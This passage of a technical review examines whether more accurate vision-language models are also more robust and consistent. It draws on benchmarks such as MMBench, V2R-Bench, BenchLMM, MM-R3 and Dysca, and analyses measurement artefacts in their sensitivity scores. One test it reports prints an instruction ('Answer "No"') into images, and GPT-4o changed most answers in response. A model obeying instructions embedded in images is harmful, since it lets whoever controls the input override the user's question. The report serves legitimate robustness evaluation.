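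In the same study, Saxena and colleagues also rank models' robustness by mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's error rate on altered images by that of a reference model. The correlation between mCE and clean accuracy is −0.85 on both benchmarks. A model with few errors on clean images starts with an advantage on mCE, even if it loses more accuracy than its rivals when images are altered. On MMMU-Pro, which is harder than MMBench, InternVL3.5-14B has the best mCE but only the fifth-lowest mean RCE.

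### Size and reasoning

Across model families, parameter count predicts how much accuracy a model loses no better than its original accuracy does. On MMBench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model loses an average of 1.9 points, while the 14-billion-parameter InternVL model loses 2.7. The smallest and largest Qwen models each lose more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of settings. However, the largest uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

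Within a family, larger models may lose slightly less. On MMBench, the average loss falls by 0.4 to 1.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters in all three families with more than one size. On MMMU-Pro, it falls in two families but rises by 3 points in Qwen's. Each trend is based on two or three models.

The model families also differ in their sensitivity to particular alterations. Strong shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in poor light, lowers MMBench scores by more than 12 points for Gemma and the InternVL models, but by only 5 to 6 for Qwen and Molmo. Under strong upsampling, the Molmo models lose the most, 33.5 points on average, and the Qwen models the least, 28.7. An average over 133 settings hides these differences, and a different mix of alterations could change the order. When only each model's worst setting is counted, the correlation between loss and clean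 accuracy on MMBench shrinks from −0.54 to −0.18.

Thinking models score higher on MMMU-Pro than direct-answering models of the same family and size, but they lose more on average when the image is degraded or restyled. The 4-billion-parameter Thinking model scores 43.5%, 12 points more than the direct model, but loses 2.5 points on average, while the direct model gains half a point. The 8-billion-parameter Thinking model scores 50.0% and loses 3.8 points, while the direct model scores 35.2% and loses 0.5. The largest loss from a single setting is more than twice as large for the Thinking model at both sizes, reaching 19 points at 4 billion parameters and 23 at 8 billion.

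This fits the positive correlation on MMMU-Pro. A model that answers few questions correctly can lose only a little accuracy when the image changes, and some of the extra questions that the Thinking models get right presumably depend on details in the picture. On MMBench, where reasoning adds only 0.9 points to either model's score, it leaves the average loss almost unchanged for the smaller model and raises it by about half a point for the larger. The Thinking models were also trained differently and their output is partly random, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

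### Moving, turning and shrinking an object

An object's distance, position, orientation and background can all change without the image being degraded. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built V2R-Bench to vary these four things. They tested 21 models on two basic tasks: naming an object and saying which of eight directions an arrow points in.

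When the object's position varied, 16 of the 21 models named fewer than 7% of the objects correctly. GPT-4o did best, with 31.5%. Where accuracy was broken down by position, most models did better near the edges of the picture than in the middle. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, got 36% of arrows right near the edges and 27% in the middle. LLaVA's accuracy fell as the object shrank to about a hundredth of the picture, and stayed low for smaller objects.

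For robustness, Fan and colleagues combine three things: how little accuracy varies between conditions, how similar the model's outputs are, and a rating by a language model. The first part is

consistency = 1 − standard deviation of accuracy across the variations

with accuracy between 0 and 1. GPT-4o has the highest robustness when the position varies, at 98.3 out of 100, as well as the highest accuracy. But Phi-3-Vision names only 1.5% of the objects correctly and still gets 96.8, while Molmo-7B is right 26% of the time and gets 91.1. Over all 21 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness on this task is only about 0.1, partly because a model that is nearly always wrong varies little.

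In V2R-Bench, some models do well under one kind of image variation and badly under another. GLM-4V-9B is the best at naming objects when their size varies, with 38.1%, and the worst when the background varies, with 1.2%. GPT-4o and Molmo-7B stay between 26% and 32% under all four variations. V2R-Bench has no separate score on ordinary images, so it can't show directly whether models that rank higher on ordinary images also rank higher on varied ones.

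Fan and colleagues report that larger models are consistently more robust than smaller ones with the same architecture. The clearest example is Llama-3.2, whose robustness to changes in position rises from 92.5 with 11 billion parameters to 97.5 with 90 billion. The two H2OVL models show the same pattern, but most of the other families are represented by successive versions rather than different sizes. These results agree with the small advantage of larger models on MMBench but add little evidence for it.

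Some of these figures may be wrong. InternVL-Mono and Llama-3.2-11B have identical accuracies to the decimal in all eight conditions, and Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B share seven of their eight robustness values despite very different accuracies. These matches are unlikely to be coincidences. If rows were copied by mistake, the correlation of 0.1 is unreliable, but the broader observation that weak models can look steady doesn't depend on any one row.

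Fan and colleagues also looked for where the models lose information by training a simple classifier to read an arrow's direction from the vectors inside each model. For LLaVA-1.5, the classifier was right 82.6% of the time on the visual encoder's output, but only 11.7% of the time after the connector had converted the vectors for the backbone, no better than guessing among eight directions. For Qwen2-VL, it was right every time at both points. Yet Qwen2-VL itself names the direction correctly only about 40 to 50% of the time, so a model can fail to use information it has.

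### Paintings, sketches and X-rays

A change of style is closer to what Dysca measures with SC, its score for sensitivity to image style. *BenchLMM* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of models across styles, tested ten models on ordinary photographs and on cartoons, handmade objects, paintings, sketches and tattoos, with 100 images for each artistic style. ChatGPT graded how close each answer came to the right one. The models are long out of date, but the results show how easily a fall in scores can be misread.

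| Model | Photographs (%) | Five artistic styles (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 81.5 | 62.6 | 18.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.6 | 59.3 | 15.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 73.9 | 55.3 | 18.6 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 72.7 | 58.9 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| MiniGPT4-v2-7B | 66.4 | 35.5 | 30.9 |
| Otter-7B | 64.8 | 44.1 | 20.7 |
| MiniGPT4-13B | 56.9 | 40.0 | 16.9 |
| LLaVA-13B | 56.6 | 48.8 | 7.8 |
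| MiniGPT4-7B | 45.6 | 36.9 | 8.7 |

Models that score higher on photographs also tend to score higher on art, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of scores. There are exceptions, and Cai and colleagues conclude that a better result on photographs doesn't guarantee a better one in other styles. Their example is InstructBLIP, whose 7-billion-parameter version is 1.2 points ahead on photographs but 3.6 behind on art. MiniGPT4-v2 is a stronger example, ranking sixth on photographs and last on art.

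Higher-scoring models don't lose less when the image is degraded or restyled. Models with higher photograph scores tend to lose more points (correlation +0.38), but they don't seem to be more fragile in proportion to their scores, since the correlation falls to 0.03 when each loss is divided by the photograph score. GPT-4V loses 23% of its score and MiniGPT4-7B loses 19%, although GPT-4V's loss in points is more than twice as large.

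These differences reflect content as well as style, because the paintings and sketches show different scenes from the photographs and come with different questions. To separate the two, Cai and colleagues used the image generator DALL-E 3 to redraw the original photographs in the five styles, and tested two models on the results. LLaVA-1.5-13B scores 1.9 points higher than InstructBLIP-13B on the photographs but lower on the redrawn versions, where it averages 57.1% and InstructBLIP 64.0%. Most of that gap comes from the tattoo style, where LLaVA scores 41.2% and InstructBLIP 65.0%. The redrawing test is the closest the study comes to a covariate shift, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the redrawn pictures may lack details needed to answer the questions.

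Prompting the models to determine the style of the image before answering recovered some of the lost accuracy. On the original artistic images, LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 5.8 points and InstructBLIP-13B gained 3.6. The models therefore still had some of the information they needed, and a different prompt could change how sensitive they appear.

BenchLMM also includes infrared, X-ray and medical scans, as well as tasks such as reading satellite images and choosing a driving action. Models' ranking on ordinary photographs is a weaker guide to their results on these tests. Its correlation with the average over the five kinds of sensor is 0.53 for the nine models that answered all of them (GPT-4V refused the medical images), and its correlation with the average over the five applications is 0.66. These tests require knowledge that ordinary photographs don't, such as how to recognise a disease on a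 scan. Cai and colleagues point out that models also do badly on security X-rays, even though these show familiar objects such as knives and hammers. Still, a low score on a medical scan is weak evidence of whether a model can cope with a change in appearance.

### Tests of newer models

Among newer and stronger models, the higher-scoring group also stays ahead when images are degraded but loses about as many points as the lower-scoring group. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that accept text, images and sound, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. On clean inputs, the six proprietary models score between 75% and 84% and the eight open ones between 64% and 74%. Strong image noise lowers the proprietary models' scores by 11.6 points on average and the open models' by 11.3. As a share of the clean score, the proprietary models lose slightly less.

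The open model Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus loses only 3.3 points to noise. Without it, the average loss of the open models would be about 12.5 points, so a single model can change such a comparison a lot.

*SnapBench* (2026) tested 16 models that search for matching items instead of answering questions, and found that some models with higher scores on clean images lose more when the images are corrupted. SigLIP-SO400M does well on clean images but loses heavily under severe corruption, while GME-2B starts lower and loses less on average. The paper concludes that clean performance does not predict robustness. But as a group, the models built on VLMs score about 13 points higher than the older type on clean images and also lose less when the images are corrupted.

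*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) found a comparable pattern for deliberate manipulation, which is a different problem from blur or bad light. Higher clean accuracy went with lower average vulnerability but did not guarantee it.

Most of these tests use artificial damage, and their rankings may not hold for real footage. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests video question answering on both synthetic corruption and a set of 572 real-world clips, and finds that model rankings can reverse between them. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most accurate model on the real clips, and Kimi K3 is the most accurate open-weight model, at 85.4%. Larger models are generally more accurate, but they don't always lose less accuracy under synthetic corruption. Rankings also vary with difficulty. Kimi K3 scores higher than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next overall but lower at one difficulty level.

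## Do more accurate models give the same answer more often?

Across models, higher accuracy tends to go with more consistent answers, but there are large exceptions. Average accuracy can't settle the question, because changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right. Two studies counted the changed answers directly. Their results also show that, within a single model, the answers that stay the same are more often right. This pattern is easy to confuse with the one across models.

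### Rephrased questions, restyled images and masked objects

*MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on three tasks. In the first, GPT-3.5 wrote three new versions of each question. In the second, software redrew photographs of landmarks and rooms in three artistic styles and in greyscale, and the model had to describe the place in two sentences. In the third, the model had to identify an object covered by lines or a solid shape, and the type of mask varied while the object stayed the same.

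An answer counts as accurate if it contains the reference answer word for word. To measure consistency, a text-comparison model turns each answer into a vector and computes the similarity of every pair of answers to the same item. Two answers match if their similarity is at least 0.7, and a model's consistency is the share of pairs that match. For example, the answers "columbia", "north face" and "no" have similarities between 0.14 and 0.27, so their consistency is zero, although one of them is right.

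The table lists the models in order of accuracy on rephrased questions and gives their accuracy and consistency in per cent. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Rephrased: accuracy | Rephrased: consistency | Restyled: accuracy | Restyled: consistency | Masked: accuracy | Masked: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 50.2 | 55.3 | 9.7 | 52.6 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 60.9 | 16.3 | 79.6 | 51.7 | 49.5 |
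| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.4 | 58.3 | 13.7 | 53.4 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.3 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 23.1 | 20.1 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.0 | 48.5 | 10.5 | 50.1 | 28.7 | 68.0 |
| BLIP-3 | 30.9 | 47.7 | 11.9 | 51.4 | 28.0 | 40.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 30.4 | 36.7 | 9.0 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| MoE-LLaVA | 28.9 | 45.3 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 25.2 | 39.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 25.1 | 48.2 | 13.0 | 38.4 | 27.9 | 82.4 |

The more accurate models in the table tend to be more consistent, though Chou and colleagues are correct that this is not always so. The rank correlation between accuracy and consistency, calculated from the table, is 0.78 for rephrased questions, 0.75 for restyled images and 0.52 for masked objects. With nine models, the first two are just large enough to distinguish from chance.

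The biggest reversal between accuracy and consistency is on the masked objects. Gemini is the most accurate model at 55.3%, but only 45.2% of its pairs of answers match. BLIP-2 is right half as often but has by far the highest consistency, 82.4%. On restyled images, BLIP-2 and MoE-LLaVA are almost equally accurate, yet MoE-LLaVA's consistency is 32 points higher. On rephrased questions, GPT-4V ranks first in accuracy but fourth in consistency, level with Qwen-VL-Chat, which is 14 points less accurate.

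Some of these reversals have causes unrelated to perception. When a mask hid much of the object, GPT-4V often replied that it could not answer. Qwen-VL-Chat, MoE-LLaVA and BLIP-3 tended to mention the mask's colour or shape, so their answers changed when the mask did.

The positive correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because right answers to the same question nearly always agree. When Chou and colleagues calculated consistency for wrong answers alone, its correlation with model accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.28 for rephrased questions and from 0.52 to 0.32 for masked objects. So the more accurate models are only slightly more consistent when they are wrong.

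The correlation stays at 0.75 for restyled images, but only because nearly all the answers count as wrong. No model scores above 16.3%, since a two-sentence description seldom contains the exact reference label. Accuracy on this task probably depends as much on how a model words its descriptions as on what it recognises.

### How consistent could a model be?

A perfect model wouldn't reach 100% on this test, because some altered questions and images aren't equivalent to the originals. For example, one question asks how many organisations don't plan to use social media when screening employees. The rephrased version asks how many don't currently use it or don't intend to, which is a slightly different group.

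Chou and colleagues had people check 300 rephrased questions and 300 restyled images, and they judged 93% of the questions and 86% of the images equivalent to the originals. Consistency compares pairs of altered versions, so both versions need to be faithful. If the faults occur at random, this is true of about 86% of rephrased pairs (0.93 × 0.93) and 74% of restyled pairs (0.86 × 0.86). Consistency can exceed these figures, since a model can give the same answer to two questions that differ slightly. But they suggest that GPT-4o, at 79.6%, has little room to improve on restyled images, while even the best result on rephrased questions, 60.9%, is far below what is possible.

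The similarity threshold can also lower a model's consistency score when the model recognises every version of a picture. BLIP-2 identified the inside of a bus in all four styles of one picture, which gave it an accuracy of 100%. But one answer also mentioned stained glass windows, presumably because of the mosaic style, and this lowered the model's consistency to 50%.

Restyling removes more detail from small images, which further limits how consistent a model's answers can be. LLaVA's consistency was 31.3% when the images were reduced to 224 by 224 pixels before restyling, and 60.6% at 1,024 by 1,024.

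Randomness is a more serious problem for comparing models. A setting called temperature controls how much chance goes into each word of an answer, and the models didn't all run at the same temperature. To measure the effect, Chou and colleagues asked each model the same question four times. BLIP-2 and LLaVA, with temperature set to zero, gave the same answer every time. GPT-4o's answers matched in 85.4% of pairs, and mPLUG-Owl2's in only 58.6%.

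mPLUG-Owl2 has the lowest consistency in the table on both rephrased questions and masked objects, and most of this seems to come from the temperature of 0.7 at which it ran. At 0.2, its consistency rises from 36.7% to 48.6% on rephrased questions, about the same as LLaVA's. On masked objects it doubles, from 27.6% to 55.4%, while accuracy rises by only 2.9 points.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested seven models in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* and found that image changes much smaller than restyling or masking also alter answers. They shifted each image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, moving the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. They also added or cropped a narrow border, shrank the image to 90%, rotated it by 30 degrees, or printed a short text such as 'Answer "No"' across it. The models answered questions from NaturalBench,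 which pairs each question with two images that require different answers, so a model can't succeed by ignoring the image. Unlike most models in *MM-R3*, these ran without randomness except where noted in the study.

The table gives the percentage of images for which at least one version of each alteration changed the model's answer. There were eight sideways shifts, for instance, but only one plain reduction in size, so the columns aren't comparable. The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini, answered questions on 560 images, and the other models answered questions on the full set.

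| Model | Accuracy (%) | Sideways shift | Padding or cropping | Tilt | Shrinking | Printed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 6 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 8 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | not reported | 24 | 21 | 30 | 9 | 28 |
| InternVL | not reported | 14 | 14 | 21 | 2 | 12 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | not reported | 14 | 13 | 27 | 2 | 13 |
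| LLaVA-1.5-7B | not reported | 11 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 9 |

A single sideways shift changed 4% to 8% of answers, depending on the model. This is close to the 6% that Wani and colleagues found for a small Qwen model. The printed-text test differs because the text gives the model an instruction, so GPT-4o's 92% probably reflects its readiness to follow instructions more than its vision.

The three models with a reported accuracy show no sign that higher accuracy brings fewer changed answers. But their accuracies are within 3.3 points of each other, and their results for shifts, padding and tilting are just as close, so a relationship would be hard to see.

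Surprisingly, LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, is the steadiest in every column. The reason may be mostly its image preprocessing rather than how well it understands the pictures. It reduces every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 4-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of just over one pixel. The same kind of preprocessing would explain why shrinking the image hardly affects LLaVA, InternVL or Phi but changes 8% to 9% of the Qwen models' answers. The larger of the two Qwen models is steadier on every test.

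Some of the changes after tilting are legitimate, because NaturalBench includes questions about directions and positions. But when Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out the questions whose answers shouldn't depend on orientation, many of those answers changed too. How often answers change also depends on the type of question. On another dataset, SeedBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer changed under at least one sideways shift for 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

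The study's only figures for text changes come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench. Ten paraphrases of each question produced at least one new answer for 33% of the samples. Translations into 11 languages, with a request to answer in English, did so for 39%. A second language model wrote both sets, and the study reports no human check of them, so some of the changed answers may be due to faulty paraphrases or translations.

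### Steady answers and steady models

The question so far has been whether more accurate models are steadier. Whether a given model's steady answers are more often right is a separate matter, and a positive result on one doesn't imply a positive result on the other. Two invented models show why:

| | Answers that stay the same | Right when steady | Right when unsteady | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
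| Model A | 60% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | 35% | 67% |

In both models, steady answers are much more likely to be right. Yet model B is steadier and less accurate.

*MM-R3* reports that, for every model on every task, consistency is lower among wrong answers than among all answers. On masked objects, BLIP-2's consistency is 82.4% across all answers and 77.8% across wrong ones, while Gemini's is 45.2% and 28.6%. Correct answers are therefore more consistent within each of these models, even though BLIP-2 is much more consistent than Gemini and much less accurate.

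Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, used the pattern within a model for selective answering, in which a system withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. The VLM first answers a question about a picture. A smaller model then uses the picture and that answer to write up to five new questions that should have the same answer. The VLM answers these too, and its consistency is the share on which it repeats its first answer.

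On all three datasets, BLIP's answers were more often right when they stayed the same across more of the new questions. On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, BLIP could answer its most confident 25% of questions with a 20% error rate. Among the questions where all five new answers agreed with the first, it could answer 44% at the same error rate. For a second model, ALBEF, the share rose from 21% to 47%.

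That is good evidence that consistent answers are safer, but the method let the model answer fewer questions overall. Only about 40% of OK-VQA questions passed the test of five agreeing answers, and the model could answer 44% of those, or about 18% of the whole set. Using confidence alone, it could answer 25%.

The link was weakest on AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool vision-language models. At an error rate of 30%, BLIP could answer 9% of all AdVQA questions but only 4% of those with full agreement across wordings. This may be because a misleading question can lead a model to the same mistake however the question is worded.

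Many of the generated questions weren't real rephrasings. When the answer for a picture was "water", the generated questions included "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?". Khan and Fu were surprised that the method still worked. It may have worked because such questions test whether the answer fits the picture as well as whether the wording matters.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same relationship with real paraphrases and small image changes. (Their introduction mentions a negative correlation between stability and accuracy, but their results show a positive one.) Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the original NaturalBench questions correctly. Its accuracy was 85% on questions where its answer stayed the same across all the paraphrases, and 88% where it stayed the same across all the image changes. Accuracy reached 91% where the answer also stayed the same under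 translation, but only 43% of the questions met that standard.

We can estimate from these figures that when at least one image change altered the model's answer, its original answer was right about 56% of the time, not much better than guessing between two answers.

Confidence explains much of the link between accuracy and stability. When a model gives two options similar probabilities, a small change can reverse their order, and the model also tends to get such questions wrong. The model's confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with stability under image changes, but only 0.28 with stability under paraphrase.

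Different models also give unstable answers to some of the same questions. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which samples were stable for small open models and trained a simple classifier to predict from this whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. The classifier picked out 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were right. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence, with the same share right, picked out only 21%. The 92% is a modest improvement on Gemini's overall accuracy of 82%.

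This result probably reflects how hard the questions are, so it doesn't show which model is steadier. A picture that confuses several small models is probably hard, and Gemini is more likely to get it wrong too. The prediction would work equally well if Gemini changed its answers more often than any of the small models.

### Can consistency rise without accuracy?

If accuracy and consistency were two measures of one ability, training that improved one should improve the other by a similar amount. Chou and colleagues tested this with an adapter, a small network placed in front of the backbone of BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5-7B. It condenses the image and question vectors and adds three new vectors at the start of the backbone's input. They trained the adapter on about 74,000 examples that don't appear in the test and kept the visual encoder and backbone fixed.

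The reported average improvements in consistency, 5.7 points for BLIP-2 and 12.5 for LLaVA, match the rise in mean similarity between answers. The share of pairs above the 0.7 threshold, a stricter measure, rises by about 11 and 20 points. The table gives this share and the accuracy, both in per cent, before and after adding an adapter trained for each task.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
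|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, rephrased | 25.1 | 27.6 | 48.2 | 61.8 |
| BLIP-2, restyled | 13.0 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 49.0 |
| BLIP-2, masked | 27.9 | 54.6 | 82.4 | 90.1 |
| LLaVA, rephrased | 26.9 | 31.4 | 32.5 | 43.2 |
| LLaVA, restyled | 9.6 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 32.6 |
| LLaVA, masked | 20.1 | 58.6 | 25.9 | 62.0 |

Only the results on rephrased questions fit the idea that accuracy and consistency can change separately. On those questions, consistency rose by 13.6 and 10.7 points for the two models, while accuracy rose by 2.5 and 4.5. On masked objects, accuracy rose more than consistency for both models, and averaged over the three tasks, accuracy rose by about 17 points for each. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training, which had taught them to answer ordinary questions but not to describe restyled pictures or guess hidden objects, so the adapter taught them those tasks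 as well.

LLaVA's gains are also less convincing because its "before" results were measured at a temperature of 0.7, unlike the zero-temperature results in the first table. At temperature zero without the adapter, its consistency is 48.5%, 50.1% and 68.0% on the three tasks, higher each time than with the adapter. Setting the temperature to zero would have improved LLaVA's consistency more than the extra training did. BLIP-2's results don't depend on temperature, so its gain on rephrased questions is the better evidence.

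Accuracy and consistency also don't always rise together when model size increases. LLaVA's accuracy on restyled images was almost the same at 7 and 13 billion parameters (10.5% and 10.6%), but its consistency rose from 50.1% to 67.4%. On masked objects, the larger model was 6.2 points more accurate but 3.4 points less consistent.

The clearest evidence that consistency can improve much more than accuracy comes from a later method that needs no training in advance. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, adjust a model while it is answering, using several versions of the same input. One part of the method reduces the differences between the model's predictions for these versions, and another pulls them towards a consensus answer. On rephrased questions, the consistency of LLaVA-NeXT rose from 49.2% to 83.4%, while its accuracy rose only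 from 42.9% to 44.5%.

The method optimises for agreement, so the rise in consistency is expected. With accuracy at 44.5%, at most 44.5% of the pairs can consist of two right answers. At least 39% of all pairs must therefore contain answers that agree even though at least one is counted as wrong.

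## How much of the pattern comes from the way sensitivity is measured?

Accuracy limits how much a model's results can change, so perception scores and sensitivity would be somewhat related even if steadiness had nothing to do with perception. On several measures, a model that guesses and a model that is nearly perfect both have little room to vary. Sampling noise, unreadable answers and models that hardly use the picture also distort the comparison. In Dysca, the published percentages suggest that ten of the 26 models answered a different set of questions from the rest.

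### How high SQ can go

SQ, Dysca's measure of format sensitivity, is the square of half the gap between a model's chance-corrected scores on multiple choice and true-or-false. Call the mean of the two scores m and half the gap d. If both scores, m + d and m − d, lie between 0 and 100, d can't be larger than m or larger than 100 − m, so

SQ ≤ (the smaller of m and 100 − m)²

A model with a mean of 10 or 90 can have an SQ of at most 100. A model with a mean of 50 can reach 2,500, the highest possible SQ, if it is perfect in one format and guesses in the other.

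Zhang and colleagues list every model's accuracy on 20 subtasks in both formats. For six models, the table below shows the averages of these accuracies, corrected for chance, along with SQ and its limit.

| Model | Multiple choice, corrected | True-or-false, corrected | Mean | SQ | Highest possible SQ | Gap as share of largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT-7B) | 3 | −4 | −1 | 13 | – | – |
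| Emu2-Chat | 92 | 5 | 48 | 1,890 | 2,340 | 90% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 85 | 29 | 57 | 810 | 1,850 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 73 | 77 | 14 | 540 | 16% |
| XComposer2-VL | 91 | 84 | 88 | 12 | 150 | 28% |
| GLM-4V | 95 | 90 | 92 | 7 | 60 | 34% |

The published SQ values are higher. Emu2-Chat's is 2,497.9, close to the maximum for any model and above 2,340, the most possible with its own scores. Calculating SQ for each subtask and then averaging gives about 1,940, so the order of calculation doesn't explain the difference.

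BLIP-2 with the OPT-7B backbone gets 27% of multiple-choice questions and 48% of true-or-false questions right, about the same as guessing. Its perception score is the second lowest of the 26 models, but its published SQ of 50.2 is the fourth lowest, which ranks it ahead of GPT-4o at 67.4.

Among the top-scoring models, GLM-4V's scores limit its SQ to at most 60, while GPT-4o's limit is nine times as high. GLM-4V has the lowest SQ in the table, but GPT-4o is arguably steadier because its SQ is a smaller share of its maximum.

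Very low and very high scores both lower SQ, so SQ tends to rise and then fall as the score increases. A rank correlation describes this pattern poorly because the rise and fall cancel out.

But the limit allows a large gap without causing one. A model that scored 48 in both formats would have the same mean as Emu2-Chat and an SQ of 0. Emu2-Chat's 87-point gap is large on any measure and needs another explanation.

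One of Dysca's cleaning steps pushes the strongest models' scores towards the top of the scale, where SQ has to be small. Zhang and colleagues removed questions that the six best models answered wrongly. They report that nearly all the removed questions were faulty, so the step was reasonable, but it would also remove sound questions that were too hard for those models.

The perception score also overlaps with SQ. It is the average of the multiple-choice, true-or-false and free-form scores, so two thirds of it comes from the same results as SQ. If Emu2-Chat did as well on true-or-false as on multiple choice, its true-or-false accuracy would be 96% instead of 52%, and its perception score would rise from 63.6 to about 78, level with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gap between formats therefore lowers the perception score and raises SQ. This makes higher-scoring models look less sensitive to format even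 if better perception doesn't reduce that sensitivity. Taking the perception score from a different benchmark would avoid the problem.

### How many answers can switch

Accuracy also limits how often answers can switch between right and wrong. Let p be a model's accuracy before a change, q its accuracy afterwards, and r the share of questions it gets right both times. Then p − r of the questions went from right to wrong and q − r from wrong to right, a total of p + q − 2r. Since r can't be larger than p or q, and can't be smaller than 0 or than p + q − 1,

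|p − q| ≤ share that switches ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

If accuracy is 60% both before and after a change to the question format or image, anywhere from 0% to 80% of the answers can switch between right and wrong. At 90% accuracy, the maximum is 20%. In the study by Saxena and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B scored 85.3% on MMBench, so up to 29% of its answers could switch without changing its accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 90.7%, which lowers the maximum to 19%.

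If a model's errors fell on a new random set of questions each time and its accuracy p stayed the same, it would switch between right and wrong on 2p(1 − p) of the questions. This is 48% for a model that is right 60% of the time and 18% for one that is right 90% of the time. Suppose the first model switches on 24% of questions and the second on 18%. The second switches less often, but its rate equals the one expected from random errors, while the first model's rate is half of what random errors would produce. Dividing each model's observed rate by its random rate makes the comparison fairer.

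These limits leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which matter most for weak models. If a model's accuracy is 30% both before and after, at most 60% of its answers can switch between right and wrong, but every answer can change.

### Noise in SC, and two sets of questions

SC, Dysca's measure of sensitivity to image style, is the variance of a model's score over 51 styles. Even if style made no difference, the 51 scores would vary a little, because each comes from a limited number of questions. For n questions and an accuracy of p, this noise alone gives a variance, in squared percentage points, of

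10,000 × p(1 − p) / n

Dysca has about 156,000 questions on clean images, or roughly 3,060 per style. At 80% accuracy, the noise is about 0.5. GLM-4V has the best published SC, 0.8, so more than half of that score could be noise. This estimate is approximate because it assumes that every style has the same number of questions, that errors are independent and that every answer is either right or wrong. Dysca has about two questions per image, so errors may not be independent, and software grades the free-form descriptions by similarity.

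The models probably answered fewer questions than the released set contains. GLM-4V's scores on television programmes are 97.06% for multiple choice and 89.47% for true-or-false, which would fit 33 right answers out of 34 and 34 out of 38. Inferring question counts this way for all 20 subtasks gives about 11,500 questions in each of these two formats, compared with roughly 63,000 in the released set. That is about 225 questions per style in each format.

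If the score for each style is the average of the three formats, the noise is the sum of the three formats' variances divided by nine. Without the free-form part, which can't be estimated this way, the noise is about 0.4 for GLM-4V (published SC 0.8), 1.5 for Emu2-Chat (1.6) and 2.2 for BLIP-2 with OPT-7B (1.8). BLIP-2's SC is below its estimated noise, but a variance measured over 51 styles is itself uncertain by about a fifth. Style may therefore have no effect on the scores of Emu2-Chat and BLIP-2. The noise also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so strong models get a lower SC even if they are no steadier across styles.

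A difference in test questions might explain the highest values, which reach 8.5, but noise doesn't. On television programmes, the scores of 16 models are consistent with a set of about 34 multiple-choice questions, while those of the other ten are consistent with a set of 207. The ten are MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 backbones (three models), both LLaVA-1.5 models, Otter, Shikra, XComposer-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat.

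On true-or-false questions about image style, all ten score between 19% and 39%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The other 16 all score at least 44%. The number of models scoring below chance suggests that the larger set had faulty or unbalanced answer keys for these questions.

SC also differs between the two groups, averaging 5.8 for the ten models and 2.1 for the other 16. Eight of the ten have an SC of 5 or more, while none of the 16 exceeds 4.3. If the larger set had gone through less cleaning, and bad images were more common in some styles, any model tested on it would have looked more sensitive to style.

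The rank correlation between perception score and SC is −0.53 within the group of 16, where models with higher perception scores look steadier, but +0.53 within the group of ten. A single correlation over all 26 models mixes these opposite trends with the difference between the question sets. Comparing InstructBLIP's Flan-T5 and Vicuna versions on SC is also unreliable because they fall into different groups.

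### Models that make little use of the picture

A model that ignores the image looks steady under any change to it, whichever measure is used. BLIP-2 with OPT-7B comes close to this, scoring 35.2 in Dysca without an image, 39.5 with a clean image and 41.1 with a corrupted one. A clean image adds so little to its score that corrupting the image can't lower the score much.

Much stronger models may also ignore the relevant part of a picture on many questions. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who led *Dysca*) tested this on six VLMs. For a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", software found the spoon and blurred only that region. The paper's visual sensitivity index uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the blur, which is zero if nothing changes. If the probability of "yes" fell from 90% to 78%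 and "no" was the only alternative, the index would be about 0.05.

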